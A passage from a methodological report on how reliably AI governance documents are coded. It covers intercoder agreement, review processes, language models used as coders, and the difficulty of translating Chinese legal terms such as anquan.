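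Finally, the law itself may be ambiguous. EU legislation often has sentences such as "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework". Some students read these as obligations, because governments must act, and others as powers, because governments can make rules for others. Both readings are reasonable. A codebook that requires everyone to choose "obligation" will raise agreement, but it settles a question that the text leaves open. It would be more accurate to let coders apply both codes or record that the provision is disputed. Either option would have suited the dissent in *Van der Heijden*, which split the experts who coded it.

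One way to separate these causes is to have the same person label the same text twice. The students labelled 20 of the 200 provisions again at the end, apparently without noticing. One of them, who had agreed well with colleagues on "if–then" statements (kappa of .71 and .79), matched their own earlier labels on only 46% of passages, for a kappa of −.08. Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that annotators often found more than one answer justified. Fatigue is another possibility, since the repeat came after 30 to 50 hours of annotation, and 20 provisions is a very small sample. Still, the result is a reason for caution about projects that rely on a single expert, as several of the machine-learning studies listed by van Dijck and colleagues did. Those studies could not measure disagreement between annotators.

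### Projects that report no agreement figure

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) identifies subjects on which American and Chinese documents overlap. The team coded 44 documents in their original languages, using an adapted version of AGORA's codebook. They state that they did not use formal measures of intercoder reliability. Instead, researchers flagged uncertain cases for the team to discuss, and an editor checked samples from the whole collection. AGORA's reliability test can't show how reliable this coding was, because the team added categories, refined definitions and coded individual passages instead of whole documents.

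Two authors independently graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, then talked until they agreed. The paper doesn't report how often their initial grades matched. That omission is common and defensible in qualitative research, which often aims for a careful reading rather than a measurement, but these grades are the paper's main results. The two authors already had what they needed to publish an agreement figure with little extra work. It would have shown readers whether they had differed on one grade in twenty or one in three.

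Asking coders to flag uncertain cases can also miss disagreements. Marino and colleagues asked their experts to mark any rating they found difficult, and the experts hardly ever did, although they often disagreed. The team suspects that people struggle to tell which cases are hard. If so, flags will catch the disagreements a coder senses but miss those where two coders are confident in opposite answers.

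The Global Index on Responsible AI works on a much larger scale, with 68,138 data points. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, describe four layers of work:

- A researcher in each country finds the evidence, answers the questionnaire and justifies each answer.
- A country coordinator or regional supervisor checks that the submission is complete and well supported.
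- A global reviewer assesses the answers and the evidence, and can send the questionnaire back several times.
- A central team looks for inconsistencies between countries and between indicators.

A central forum answers questions about the rules, and an audit trail records every comment, revision and approval. This system probably catches far more errors than a single validator would. But the methodology document gives no intercoder statistic. It calls the third layer "independent assessment", but the global reviewers see the researcher's answers before they judge them, so this is second-reader validation, not independent coding.

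The index especially needs an agreement figure because most countries presumably had a single researcher. Just over 160 people, including the reviewers and coordinators, covered 135 countries. If one country's researcher is generous and another's is strict, the gap in their scores will look like a difference between the two governments. The central team's checks are partly meant to catch this, but outsiders can't tell how well they work. The index's published robustness tests don't show whether coders agree either, since they vary the weights and formulas but leave every code unchanged.

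### Second readers or independent coders?

Defenders of review can make a strong case in reply that measuring disagreement doesn't correct any records. If two coders disagree about whether a law is binding, reporting a kappa of 0.6 leaves the mistake in the database, while a ten-minute conversation may remove it. A project with limited money therefore improves its database more by spending an hour on discussion than on measurement. AGORA's team also rotates roles, so that each person annotates some instruments and validates others, and it passes unresolved disputes up to its leadership.

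The reply is right about what review is for, but it has two gaps. One is that people tend to accept an answer they can see, especially when the error is an omission. On a typical AGORA record, about 67 of the 77 codes are blank, and a validator has to reread the whole text to notice that one of those blanks should be a yes. A wrong tick is much easier to spot because it is a specific claim the validator can check against the text. Review may therefore remove false positives more reliably than false negatives, although AGORA's published figures don't show whether this happens.

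The other gap is that agreement after discussion proves very little. People defer to senior or confident colleagues, or to whoever spoke first. To avoid that, van Dijck and colleagues didn't let their students consult one another when they reconsidered their codes. One of the researchers then resolved the remaining conflicts as arbiter, and alpha for prohibitions rose to .98. The arbiter was supposed to correct errors and leave real disagreements in place, but the team found the scores suspiciously high and decided that the arbiter had more likely imposed one person's reading of the guidelines. A database that publishes only its final, reconciled codes has been through much the same process, so its consistency may partly reflect one person's views.

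Projects can measure agreement and still correct errors through discussion, because the order of the steps matters more than the budget. Two people can code a sample independently, record their answers and calculate their agreement before discussing the differences. The statistic then shows how many errors there were to fix. A sample is enough, and for the Global Index, 5% of the data would be about 3,400 points. The main obstacle is language, since the second coder has to be able to read the same documents as the country researcher.

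Where independent coding is too expensive, a team can at least test its reviewers by planting errors in a batch of records, half of them wrong ticks and half missing ones, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Publishing how often reviewers change a code would also help a little, and the Global Index's audit trail should already contain that number. But a low rate of changes could mean either that the first coders were excellent or that the reviewers approved codes without properly checking them.

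Another approach is to use the disagreement. V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that measures democracy worldwide, asks several experts about the same country and feeds their answers into a statistical model. The model assumes that each country has a true but unobserved level of, for example, harassment of journalists. Each expert perceives that level with some error and turns it into a point on a scale using personal cut-offs. By comparing experts who rated the same cases, the model estimates each expert's cut-offs and size of error, and it gives less weight to experts with larger errors. Consistently harsh experts don't lose weight for their harshness, because the model attributes it to their cut-offs. This method would suit the two lawyers in the AI Act study whose ratings leaned in opposite directions.

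Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Experts Reliable?*, examined which experts get more weight under this system, using six randomly chosen variables. Experts who reported more confidence in their answers were more reliable on five of the six. Those who rated Sweden as undemocratic or North Korea as democratic were less reliable on four. The confidence finding contrasts with the lawyers, who hardly ever flagged a hard case. A possible reason is that V-Dem asks for a confidence rating on a scale from 0 to 1, which may be easier to answer honestly than an optional box marked "difficult".

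The model gives more weight to experts who agree with the majority, so if a minority notices something the others miss, the model will treat it as noise. Marquardt and colleagues tested for this with gender, since most V-Dem experts are men, and found little sign that the model gives women's ratings less weight. They also note that they can't test the experts' accuracy directly, because there is nothing concrete to check the answers against for concepts like these. Coders of AI laws are better placed because they can check their answers against the text, even if it sometimes has two reasonable readings.

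V-Dem can work this way because it has more than 3,000 experts, many of whom rate the same countries. An index with one researcher per country has no overlapping ratings to fit a model to. It would first have to hire a second researcher in some countries, and the overlapping ratings could also be used to calculate the missing agreement figure.

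## Can language models code AI laws consistently?

Having a second person code every statute is expensive, especially when the statutes are in a dozen languages. A language model can read the same texts in an afternoon, and several AI policy projects now use one as their main coder. Models are consistent in the narrow sense that they usually repeat their answers when given the same text and instructions twice. Their accuracy is harder to establish, because the best published tests use company reports and the tests on policy documents are very small.

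### From document to label

In a typical pipeline, software gives the model a document or a set of passages. A prompt supplies the codebook, with definitions, keywords and rules for hard cases. The model returns labels, usually with a quotation as evidence for each. A person then checks some or all of the labels.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) includes the prompt for one such pipeline. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, of Japan's AI Safety Institute, wanted to compare policy documents on 15 kinds of safety activity, such as data quality and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The prompt requires the model to list every activity in a document, with a page number and an exact quotation for each. The model must then assign each activity to one of the 15 categories, explain the choice and rate its confidence from 0 to 1. If its confidence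 is below 0.6, it must mark the case as ambiguous and name the next-best category.

Quotations are useful because software can check whether they appear in the document, which catches invented passages. But a model can quote New York's bias-audit clause accurately and still give it the wrong code. Checking quotations also doesn't reveal clauses the model missed.

Allowing only one category per activity also affects the results. A duty to publish red-team findings concerns both evaluation and transparency, but the model must assign it to one, and the other may then look empty.

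### Five models score the same documents

Semitsu and colleagues used this pipeline for a "crosswalk", a comparison of two documents under a shared set of headings. They compared the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other documents, including South Korea's AI framework act and a guide from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. ChatGPT-5.2 extracted and sorted the activities once, and five other models worked from that extraction. For each of the 15 activities, these models summarised both documents and scored their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

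Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine pairs by hand, comparing the British agenda with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and with the Trump administration's 2025 action plan. On average, the models' scores differed from the experts' by between 1 and 2 points. That gap varied across models by 0.43 points for one expert and by 0.70 for each of the other two. For a given model, it varied across experts by only about 0.3.

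The models' scores were 1 to 2 points away from the experts'. In the published scores, the experts differed from one another by 0.78 points on average, and scoring all 30 comparisons as 2 without reading any documents would have produced a gap of 1.11 points from the experts. No model came closer than about 1 point, so even the best one could have beaten this strategy by only about a tenth of a point.

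The expert scores are also an imperfect benchmark. Semitsu and colleagues describe the experts' agreement as high, but the published scores give a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.65, assuming equal steps on the scale. That is just below the usual 0.67 threshold for tentative conclusions. The experts also saw the same model-written summaries and comparisons before scoring, which may have made their scores more alike.

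These results don't show how well a good pipeline could do. The five models, which included Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-120b, all had weights that anyone can download, and none was among the strongest available in 2026. The prompts contained no worked examples or detailed scoring guide, which Semitsu and colleagues think explains much of the gap. The study does show that changing only the model can change a comparison of policy documents.

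### The MIT map of AGORA

The largest project of this kind covers the documents in AGORA. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues announced it as a pilot in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (October 2025). The team, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude then coded more than 950 AGORA documents for the risks, actors and industry sectors they cover. An update of the same name, published by the MIT AI Risk Repository in April 2026, extended the map to more than 1,000 documents and added the stages of an AI system's life, legislative status and technical scope.

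CSET's summary of the pilot gives no agreement figures, and even an excellent score on six documents would be weak evidence of reliability. If a model makes a particular kind of mistake in three documents out of ten, there is about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) that the mistake won't appear in any of the six. Six documents are also too few to test each of the 24 risks in MIT's taxonomy, some of which appear in hardly any AGORA documents. A team that picks the best of five models on a small test should expect the winner to do somewhat worse on new documents, because part of its lead will have been luck.

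The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that it has evaluated the approach for reliability and that a systematic validation study is still under way. Meanwhile, staff use spot-checks to find misclassifications and improve the tool.

CSET's summary of the pilot lists "governance failure" among the three risks that the documents cover most, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative says that the model doesn't interpret this category well enough for anyone to use the finding. The category is meant for the danger that laws and institutions fail to keep up with AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the model tends to mark the category as covered wherever a document contains governance language. Nearly every AI law contains such language. The model could have made this mistake consistently across all 950 documents, in which case running it again would not have exposed the problem.

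According to learnbydoingwithsteven's newsletter summary of the April update, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* also replaced its five-point scoring scale with a three-point one (no coverage, minimal coverage, good coverage) because the shorter scale was more reliable, and rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident. MIT's own charts code "good coverage" as 3, which is consistent with a three-point scale.

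A scale with fewer points almost always increases raw agreement, even if nobody reads more carefully. On a scale from 0 to 5, for example, two of the three Japanese experts gave the same score 46% of the time. Grouping the scores into low (0–1), middle (2–3) and high (4–5) raises that to 64%, although no expert has changed an opinion. Alpha falls from 0.65 to 0.57, because chance matches are also more likely with three options and the grouping discards real information. The MIT team may well have had good reasons to use fewer points, such as clearer definitions, but only a chance-corrected figure for both scales could show that the codes improved.

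### Model-assisted extraction with more human checks

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, kept people more closely involved. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in places that have no frontier developer of their own, such as Brazil, Japan and Kenya, and used models to help extract provisions for much of the collection. Each record normally covers one section of a legal text. The team took several precautions:

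- It worked from the full official texts and never from summaries. It copied each provision word for word, in the original language and in English.
- Every AI-assisted record carried a confidence flag. Two researchers had to validate any low-confidence record before the team accepted it, and none was still flagged at publication.
- Nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well enough, so for those languages it combined AI-assisted translation with round-trip checks (translating into English and back, then comparing the result with the original). Experts resolved the differences.
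- Outside experts reviewed the findings for all 20 jurisdictions. The team interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan and had others check written reports on the rest.

These checks go well beyond occasional spot-checks, but two of them depend on a person or a model detecting a problem. A confidence flag misses mistakes made with high confidence, and a model's confidence rating may be no better a guide to errors than the flags that lawyers rarely used in the EU AI Act study.

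Round-trip translation can miss a different kind of error. The German word *Sicherheit* can mean "safety" or "security". If a model translates it as "safety" and then translates "safety" back as *Sicherheit*, the two German texts will match even if the law meant "security".

Omissions are a bigger concern, because Schwab and colleagues treat the absence of a rule as a finding. Their dataset has 205 "confirmed absences", cases where a completed search found no provision of a certain kind in a jurisdiction. If the model or the researcher overlooked a provision, the dataset could wrongly show that the country has no such rule. The country experts had a fair chance of noticing such errors, since they know which laws to expect. Schwab and colleagues accept that a search with more resources, or by native speakers, might overturn some of the absences.

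### A stronger test, on company reports

The best evidence in favour of model coding comes from company documents rather than laws. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues collected public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and extracted 7,085 passages that mention AI. GPT-5.2 coded whether each passage acknowledged an AI risk and, if so, which of the 24 risks in MIT's taxonomy. Human reviewers independently coded a random sample of 500 passages.

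On the yes/no question, Cohen's kappa between the model and a human ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, depending on the human. Between two humans, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. So the model usually agreed with people more closely than they agreed with one another, although the ranges overlap.

For the specific risks, Saeri and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels two coders share divided by the total number of different labels they used. For example, one passage from Intel warns about biased training data and about people using language models to spread misinformation and phishing emails. The model labelled it as discrimination and fraud. A coder who added a third label for false information would share two of the three labels with the model, for a similarity of 0.67. Average similarity ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between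 humans.

A model agrees with people more often than they agree with each other whenever it makes fewer random mistakes than they do. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions each person is right 85% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Two people will then give the same answer in 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of cases, while the model and a person will match in 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%. The published figures would also fit if the model and most of the reviewers shared a superficial reading that a specialist would reject.

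There are good reasons not to apply these results to legislation:

- Whether a company acknowledges a risk is a fairly concrete question. The law students who coded EU legislation also did much better on concrete items than on legal effect.
- The model judged short passages, while clauses in a statute often depend on text elsewhere.
- The pipeline handled only English. A fluent reviewer searched the seven Chinese documents by hand.
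- A reviewer went through the evidence for every combination of company and risk, or 4,800 decisions, before the team published its results. A database that publishes a model's labels unchecked can't claim the same quality.

A second study of company documents shows how much an average can hide. For *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), Jaworski and Sutton used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to code 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies and compared its labels with human labels on 474 passages. In the table, precision is the share of the model's labels that were correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model found.

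| Label | True cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company uses AI | 147 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| AI poses a risk to the company | 101 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| The company names an AI supplier | 33 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| AI has caused a specific harm | 0 | 0.00 | – |

The model rarely missed a passage that deserved a label, but it also labeled many that didn't. It must have marked about 250 passages as describing AI use when only 147 did, so counting its labels would give a total about 70% too high. All 40 of its labels for past harms were wrong. Raw agreement on that label was still 92%, because the model correctly left it off the other 434 passages. Jaworski and Sutton then reviewed every harm label in the collection by hand, which left only seven reports that disclosed a real harm.

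The MIT map also tends to have too many labels. When people review a model's labels, extra labels are less of a problem than missing ones because reviewers catch them more easily. But people still have to check the labels, and a map of 1,000 documents and 24 risks contains 24,000 ratings.

### Models can agree and still be wrong

Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models, for example by majority vote. This works well when the models make mistakes independently. If five models each get 20% of yes/no labels wrong and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if all five make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time, even though the models agree perfectly.

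Models that code laws can make the same mistakes for several reasons. They work from the same codebook, so a vague definition can mislead all of them. Their training data overlap and contain a lot of English. They may also depend on a shared earlier step. In the crosswalk study, all five models scored the activities that ChatGPT-5.2 had extracted, so any clause it missed was missing from all their scores. The pipeline also gives a similarity score of 0 when either document has nothing under a heading. A score of 0 can therefore mean that two governments take different approaches or that ChatGPT-5.2 overlooked a paragraph. Semitsu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the extraction step.

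High agreement between models is therefore weak evidence by itself that their coding is accurate. The *Governance Genome Explorer*, an online catalogue of features of governance documents, reports an alpha of 0.942 for its language-model coders. The law students' agreement at their first attempt was far lower on every code for legal effect. But alpha measures only how well the models match one another, so a misreading they all share would raise it.

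Some errors would remain even if a model read every word correctly. Schwab and colleagues found that a 2026 Japanese government procurement guideline is worded as requirements but creates no legally enforceable duty. An expert they interviewed explained that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey" and comply because they want government contracts. The researchers acknowledge that they could not have discovered this without the interview, because their method records what a text states.

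### What a sound test needs

People have to code the test documents before they see any model output. In the crosswalk study, the experts saw model-written summaries first. Jaworski and Sutton had their annotator start independently, but then reviewed only the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, and often concluded that the model's extra labels were valid. That procedure can correct many human mistakes, but it can't find errors that the annotator and the model share.

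At least two people should code each document independently, so that agreement between a model and a person can be compared with agreement between people. A kappa of 0.6 between a model and a person matches human agreement if two lawyers also reach 0.6, but falls well short of it if they reach 0.9. Jaworski and Sutton had only one annotator and acknowledge that they have no such baseline.

Studies should report results for each code, with the number of true cases, because an overall figure can hide a code as unreliable as the harm label.

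The sample also has to be large enough to reveal omissions. Suppose a code applies to 130 of 1,000 documents, and the model finds 113 of them with no false positives. It has missed 17, or 13%, of the relevant documents. If a reviewer rereads a random 50 of the 887 documents that the model left blank, there is a 37% chance that the sample will include none of those 17. A better approach is to oversample documents that are likely to contain the code, for example by using keyword search or a second model, and adjust the results for the oversampling.

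Teams should report the exact model and prompt and repeat the test when either changes. Otherwise, a database that switches models between editions could show a trend in lawmaking that comes entirely from the switch.

Finally, the test has to cover every language in the collection, with coders who read the originals. The MIT map is based mostly on American documents in English, so even a very good result there would be weak evidence of how well the same model codes a Korean decree or a Chinese departmental measure. Semitsu and colleagues ran their whole pipeline in Japanese and list the lack of comparison with other languages as a limitation. Translating everything into English first would make testing cheaper, but the human coders would then read the same translations as the model, so the test could not detect translation errors.

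## What changes when Chinese legal terms are coded in English?

When a team codes Chinese law in English, the translator has already made some of the coding decisions. A well-known example is *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". English-language codebooks usually treat the two as separate risks, so the translator's choice of word often determines the code.

### One standard, two English titles

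In 2025 China issued a national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services, which its drafters titled in English "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET, the Georgetown centre behind AGORA, published a translation in May 2026 and called it "Basic Safety Requirements". Anyone who collects documents by title could easily end up with both. In a note to the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the translators explain that they mostly write "safety" because the drafters are mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

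That reasoning fits some parts of the standard better than others. Providers must check their models for backdoors and audit open-source code for vulnerabilities, and here the translators sensibly switch to "security". Another rule requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Neither "safety" nor "security" describes that rule well.

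The translators' choices also vary, both between versions of the standard and within the draft. CSET's translation of the draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), came from the same translation company and editor as the translation of the final text. The draft's overview mentions "training data content safety" and "model security", but the matching section headings are "Data Content Security" and "Model Safety Requirements". Data annotators had to recognise "safety risks" in the draft and "safety and security risks" in the final text. The Chinese may have changed between the draft and the final text, but the variation within the draft is probably just because either word is often acceptable.

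The draft's clause on model updates is an example of how this affects a database. It requires providers to have a way of repeating their own *anquan* assessment after each important update. CSET's translation calls these "security assessments" but uses "safety assessments" in the section on scope, presumably for the same Chinese phrase. The table shows the coding for both wordings. Siddiqui and colleagues adapted the first three definitions from AGORA, and the fourth comes from AGORA's own codebook.

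| Code | Definition, shortened | "Security assessment" | "Safety assessment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Systematic evaluation of AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| Weak cybersecurity | Risks to the security of digital systems associated with AI | Yes | No |
| Poor reliability | Failure to perform as required in expected use | No | Probably |
| Harm to physical health/safety | Death, injury or a shorter life | No | No, though the name invites it |

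Two codes switch, and a careful coder could defend either column. (The adapted list has no code for safety as such, so a coder who reads "safety" has to pick the nearest risk.)

Reading the draft's appendices would help, since they suggest that the assessment is about the 31 risks. The second group on that list is discriminatory content, so a coder who read it would tick the code for bias whichever word the translator had chosen. They would find no obvious code for the first group, unless they stretched "dangerous capabilities", whose definition mentions national security. But AGORA's segment-by-segment coding ignores cross-references, so its annotators would have to rely mostly on the English word.

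### Case by case in a draft AI law

A group of Chinese legal scholars and an engineer published a proposal for a national AI law in March 2024. According to a note in CSET's translation of the proposal (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*), the translator rendered *anquan* "on a case-by-case basis".

Most of the choices between "safety" and "security" are sensible. "Supply chain security" in Article 15, "data security" in Article 25 and the "safety and reliability" of AI products in Article 7 are all natural English. Other choices are harder to explain. In Article 4 the state assures "the safety of AI", while in Article 8 developers, providers and users must "protect AI security", though the underlying phrase is probably the same. Under Article 34, companies must warn users about "safety risks" to their privacy, which most English-speaking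 lawyers would call security risks.

An analyst who searched this translation for companies' duties on AI safety would find Articles 7 and 9 but miss Article 8. Someone searching for security would find Article 8 but miss the other two. A Chinese reader who searched for *anquan* would find all three.

Chinese engineers have the same problem in their own language. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), proposes that technical writers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security, a word familiar from embassy protection and security treaties. Zhao borrows a test from two researchers on AI assurance. Safety concerns whether the system will harm its surroundings, and security concerns whether something in the surroundings will harm the system.

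One of Zhao's examples is a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every identified hazard. An attacker who gets past the check on software updates could change how the car perceives the road, so the argument would no longer hold. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check the list of hazards again and never ask for a model of the attacker.

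Zhao concedes that the strongest objection is that existing usage is too entrenched to change, since *anquan* is in the titles of the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and many standards. So the proposal leaves official names alone and applies only to new papers, textbooks and project documents. This is reasonable, but it means that *anbao* won't help anyone code the laws. It might even make coding harder for a while, because *anquan* would mean "safety" in a paper that follows Zhao but still mean both "safety" and "security" in the statute the paper discusses.

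### Filing, synthetic content, and rights and interests

*Beian* (备案) is a procedure in which a company submits documents about its product to a regulator. CSET calls it "filing". Siddiqui and colleagues describe the Chinese procedure as a "registration system", and they summarise Giardini and Fritz as finding a "licensing regime" in China for certain AI systems. Each word points to a different code:

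- "Filing" suggests disclosure, which in the adapted AGORA definitions means giving information about an AI system to third parties.
- "Registration" means notifying a regulator through a formal process.
- "Licensing" means getting the regulator's approval. "License" is also a keyword for AGORA's code "Access to business opportunities", which covers rules that grant or withhold the right to do business.

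The scholars' draft law requires providers to tell users about "licensing or public filing", which makes sense only if these are two procedures. That is a good reason not to translate *beian* as "licensing". In practice, the two are harder to tell apart. According to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, a company can't legally launch a model until it has filed the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and met its standards. Coders will therefore classify *beian* as registration if they go by the word, but as licensing if they go by the practice.

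Siddiqui and colleagues avoid the problem with a single code, "Licensing or registration", so the choice of word can't change their data. But the code groups quite different duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports from developers who trained models above a threshold of computing power, while China's filing rules apply to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

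*Shengcheng hecheng* (生成合成) combines "generate" and "synthesise", and usually describes content that AI has produced. The translation "synthetic content" makes an English reader think of deepfakes, while "generated content" also includes a chatbot's ordinary answers. With either translation, a labelling rule would get the code for technical mitigations, which covers watermarks and labels. But a coder who sees "synthetic" may also tick codes for fraud or impersonation, and may assume that the rule excludes plain text.

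*Quanyi* (权益) is translated as "rights and interests" throughout the scholars' draft. AGORA has separate codes for harm to human rights and for financial loss, and a coder who sees "rights" could easily choose the human rights code. But the draft protects the *quanyi* of organisations as well as individuals. In Article 14 the phrase refers to companies competing in a market, and in Article 24 to the owners of copyrighted data. The chapter on users is much closer to human rights, with provisions on equality, privacy and refusing automated decisions. The correct code therefore depends on whose interests are at stake, even though the translation is accurate each time.

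The term with the largest effect may be *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Article 17 of the draft provides for state support to develop the technology's basic theory. CSET translated the term as "general-purpose AI" because the draft defines it by broad abilities and many applications, not by resemblance to human thought. If CSET had chosen "artificial general intelligence", a database could record the draft as a proposal for a Chinese law that promotes AGI.

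Ambiguity in a Chinese term doesn't always affect how a law is coded. The word for "explainable" also means "interpretable", but Siddiqui and colleagues use one code for both, so it doesn't matter which word the translator chooses.

### Which words appear near "safety"?

Researchers can avoid labelling clauses by hand by using software to count which words occur together. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, did this for official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things.

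Their program joins set phrases such as "high risk" into single units and splits the Chinese text into words with the help of a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms. It then moves a window of 15 words along each text, one word at a time, and records which words share a window. The score for each pair is its normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

log₂(observed rate of sharing a window / rate expected by chance) ÷ −log₂(observed rate)

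A score of 1 means that two words always occur together, and 0 means that they share windows as often as expected by chance. For example, *anquan* is in 2,294 Chinese windows, "stability" is in 135, and 128 windows contain both. The scores imply a total of about 6,200 windows, so chance would produce about 50 shared windows. The actual number is 2.56 times that, which gives a score of 0.24.

| Rank | EU, near "safety" | US, near "safety" | China, near *anquan* |
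|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | health (0.52) | robustness (0.38) | stability (0.24) |
| 2 | security (0.32) | reliability (0.34) | evaluation or testing (0.23) |
| 3 | trustworthy AI (0.27) | risk mitigation (0.23) | rights and interests (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang infer that the EU treats AI safety like product safety, the US treats it as an engineering property, and China treats it as part of social order. If they are right, a single code for "safety" would cover three different things.

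The idea is plausible, but the evidence for the American part is extremely weak. The window is 15 words long, so each occurrence of a word falls in 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 American windows, so each word almost certainly occurs only once in the American collection. The US finding therefore rests on a single passage in which the two words appear near "safety". Guo and Zhang don't say how many documents they used. Siddiqui and colleagues quote definitions of both words from NIST's risk management framework, a central American document on AI risk, so Guo and Zhang's collection presumably leaves it out.

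More evidence supports the other two findings. "Health" occurs 83 times in the EU texts, although many of these uses probably come from the AI Act's stock phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". "Stability" may occur as few as nine times in the Chinese texts.

The 15-word window is also a problem. Guo and Zhang chose that length to match a complex policy clause. But the American texts produce only about 2,000 windows, and some 50 key terms account for about 1,900 of the words in them. The program must have dropped nearly everything else before it counted, so an American window probably stretches over several sentences. In the Chinese texts, a similar number of key terms makes up only about a third of the words, so a Chinese window covers much less of the original, and the three columns don't measure closeness in the same way.

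The comparison is also uneven because English has separate entries for "safety" and "security", while Chinese has one entry, *anquan*, for both. A fairer test would merge the two English words, or at least show the neighbours of "security" too. *Anquan* appears in 37% of the Chinese windows, which also lowers its scores. "Rights and interests" always occurs near *anquan* but still scores only 0.23.

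Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node" that links technical rules to political goals, but it scores 0.286 on their measure of how many other terms a word connects to, the same as "safety" in the EU and American texts. Their labels also shift in translation, with one table giving the most influential Chinese term as *shengcheng neirong* (generated content) and another, with the same score, as *shengcheng hecheng*.

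### Reading both countries' documents in the original

Siddiqui and colleagues did not need translators because their coders were fluent in Chinese and English. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. The coded passages are more evenly split, with 241 from China and 189 from the US.

The mix of sources also differs. Thirteen of the Chinese documents come from companies, compared with three of the American ones. Those three are technical reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the 189 American passages, 161 come from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order. The researchers acknowledge that President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Much of the American material therefore describes a policy that no longer exists.

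They graded each topic by how much the two sets agreed. Overlap was strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
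| Moderate | Robustness; bias; interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The strong grade for reliability differs from Guo and Zhang's result, in which reliability is a distinctively American idea of safety, because the two studies looked for different things. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese documents discuss reliability in similar terms. Guo and Zhang examined which words occur near *anquan*, and a Chinese document can have a whole section on reliability without using that word.

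The original texts also treat chemical risks differently, which a word count would miss. Both countries mention chemical weapons or hazardous chemicals, but a Chinese state-linked research academy that tests AI models filed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same category as gambling and pornography, while Biden's order focused on how much an AI system adds to someone's ability to build a weapon. A document-level code for chemical risks would apply to both, although one government was worried about forbidden text and the other about AI helping people build weapons.

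The grades still depend on which evidence was selected. For convening stakeholders, the Chinese evidence includes lists of organisations that helped draft various standards and scholars' draft laws that no legislature has adopted. That seems too weak to support a grade of strong agreement between two governments.

### Is Chinese "AI safety" converging with Western concerns?

Researchers who read Chinese well disagree about what *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全, AI safety or AI security) now means in official use.

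In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Matt Sheehan (2024), a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress. In an interview a month later, *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Colville and Sheehan (2024) discussed whether officials were coming to terms with existential dangers. More recently, a Chinese roadmap for AI standards showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

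Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further and wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". His evidence, in *Import AI 422*, is a study of roughly 100 pages by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models. The laboratory examined similar risks to those Western researchers study and reached similar results.

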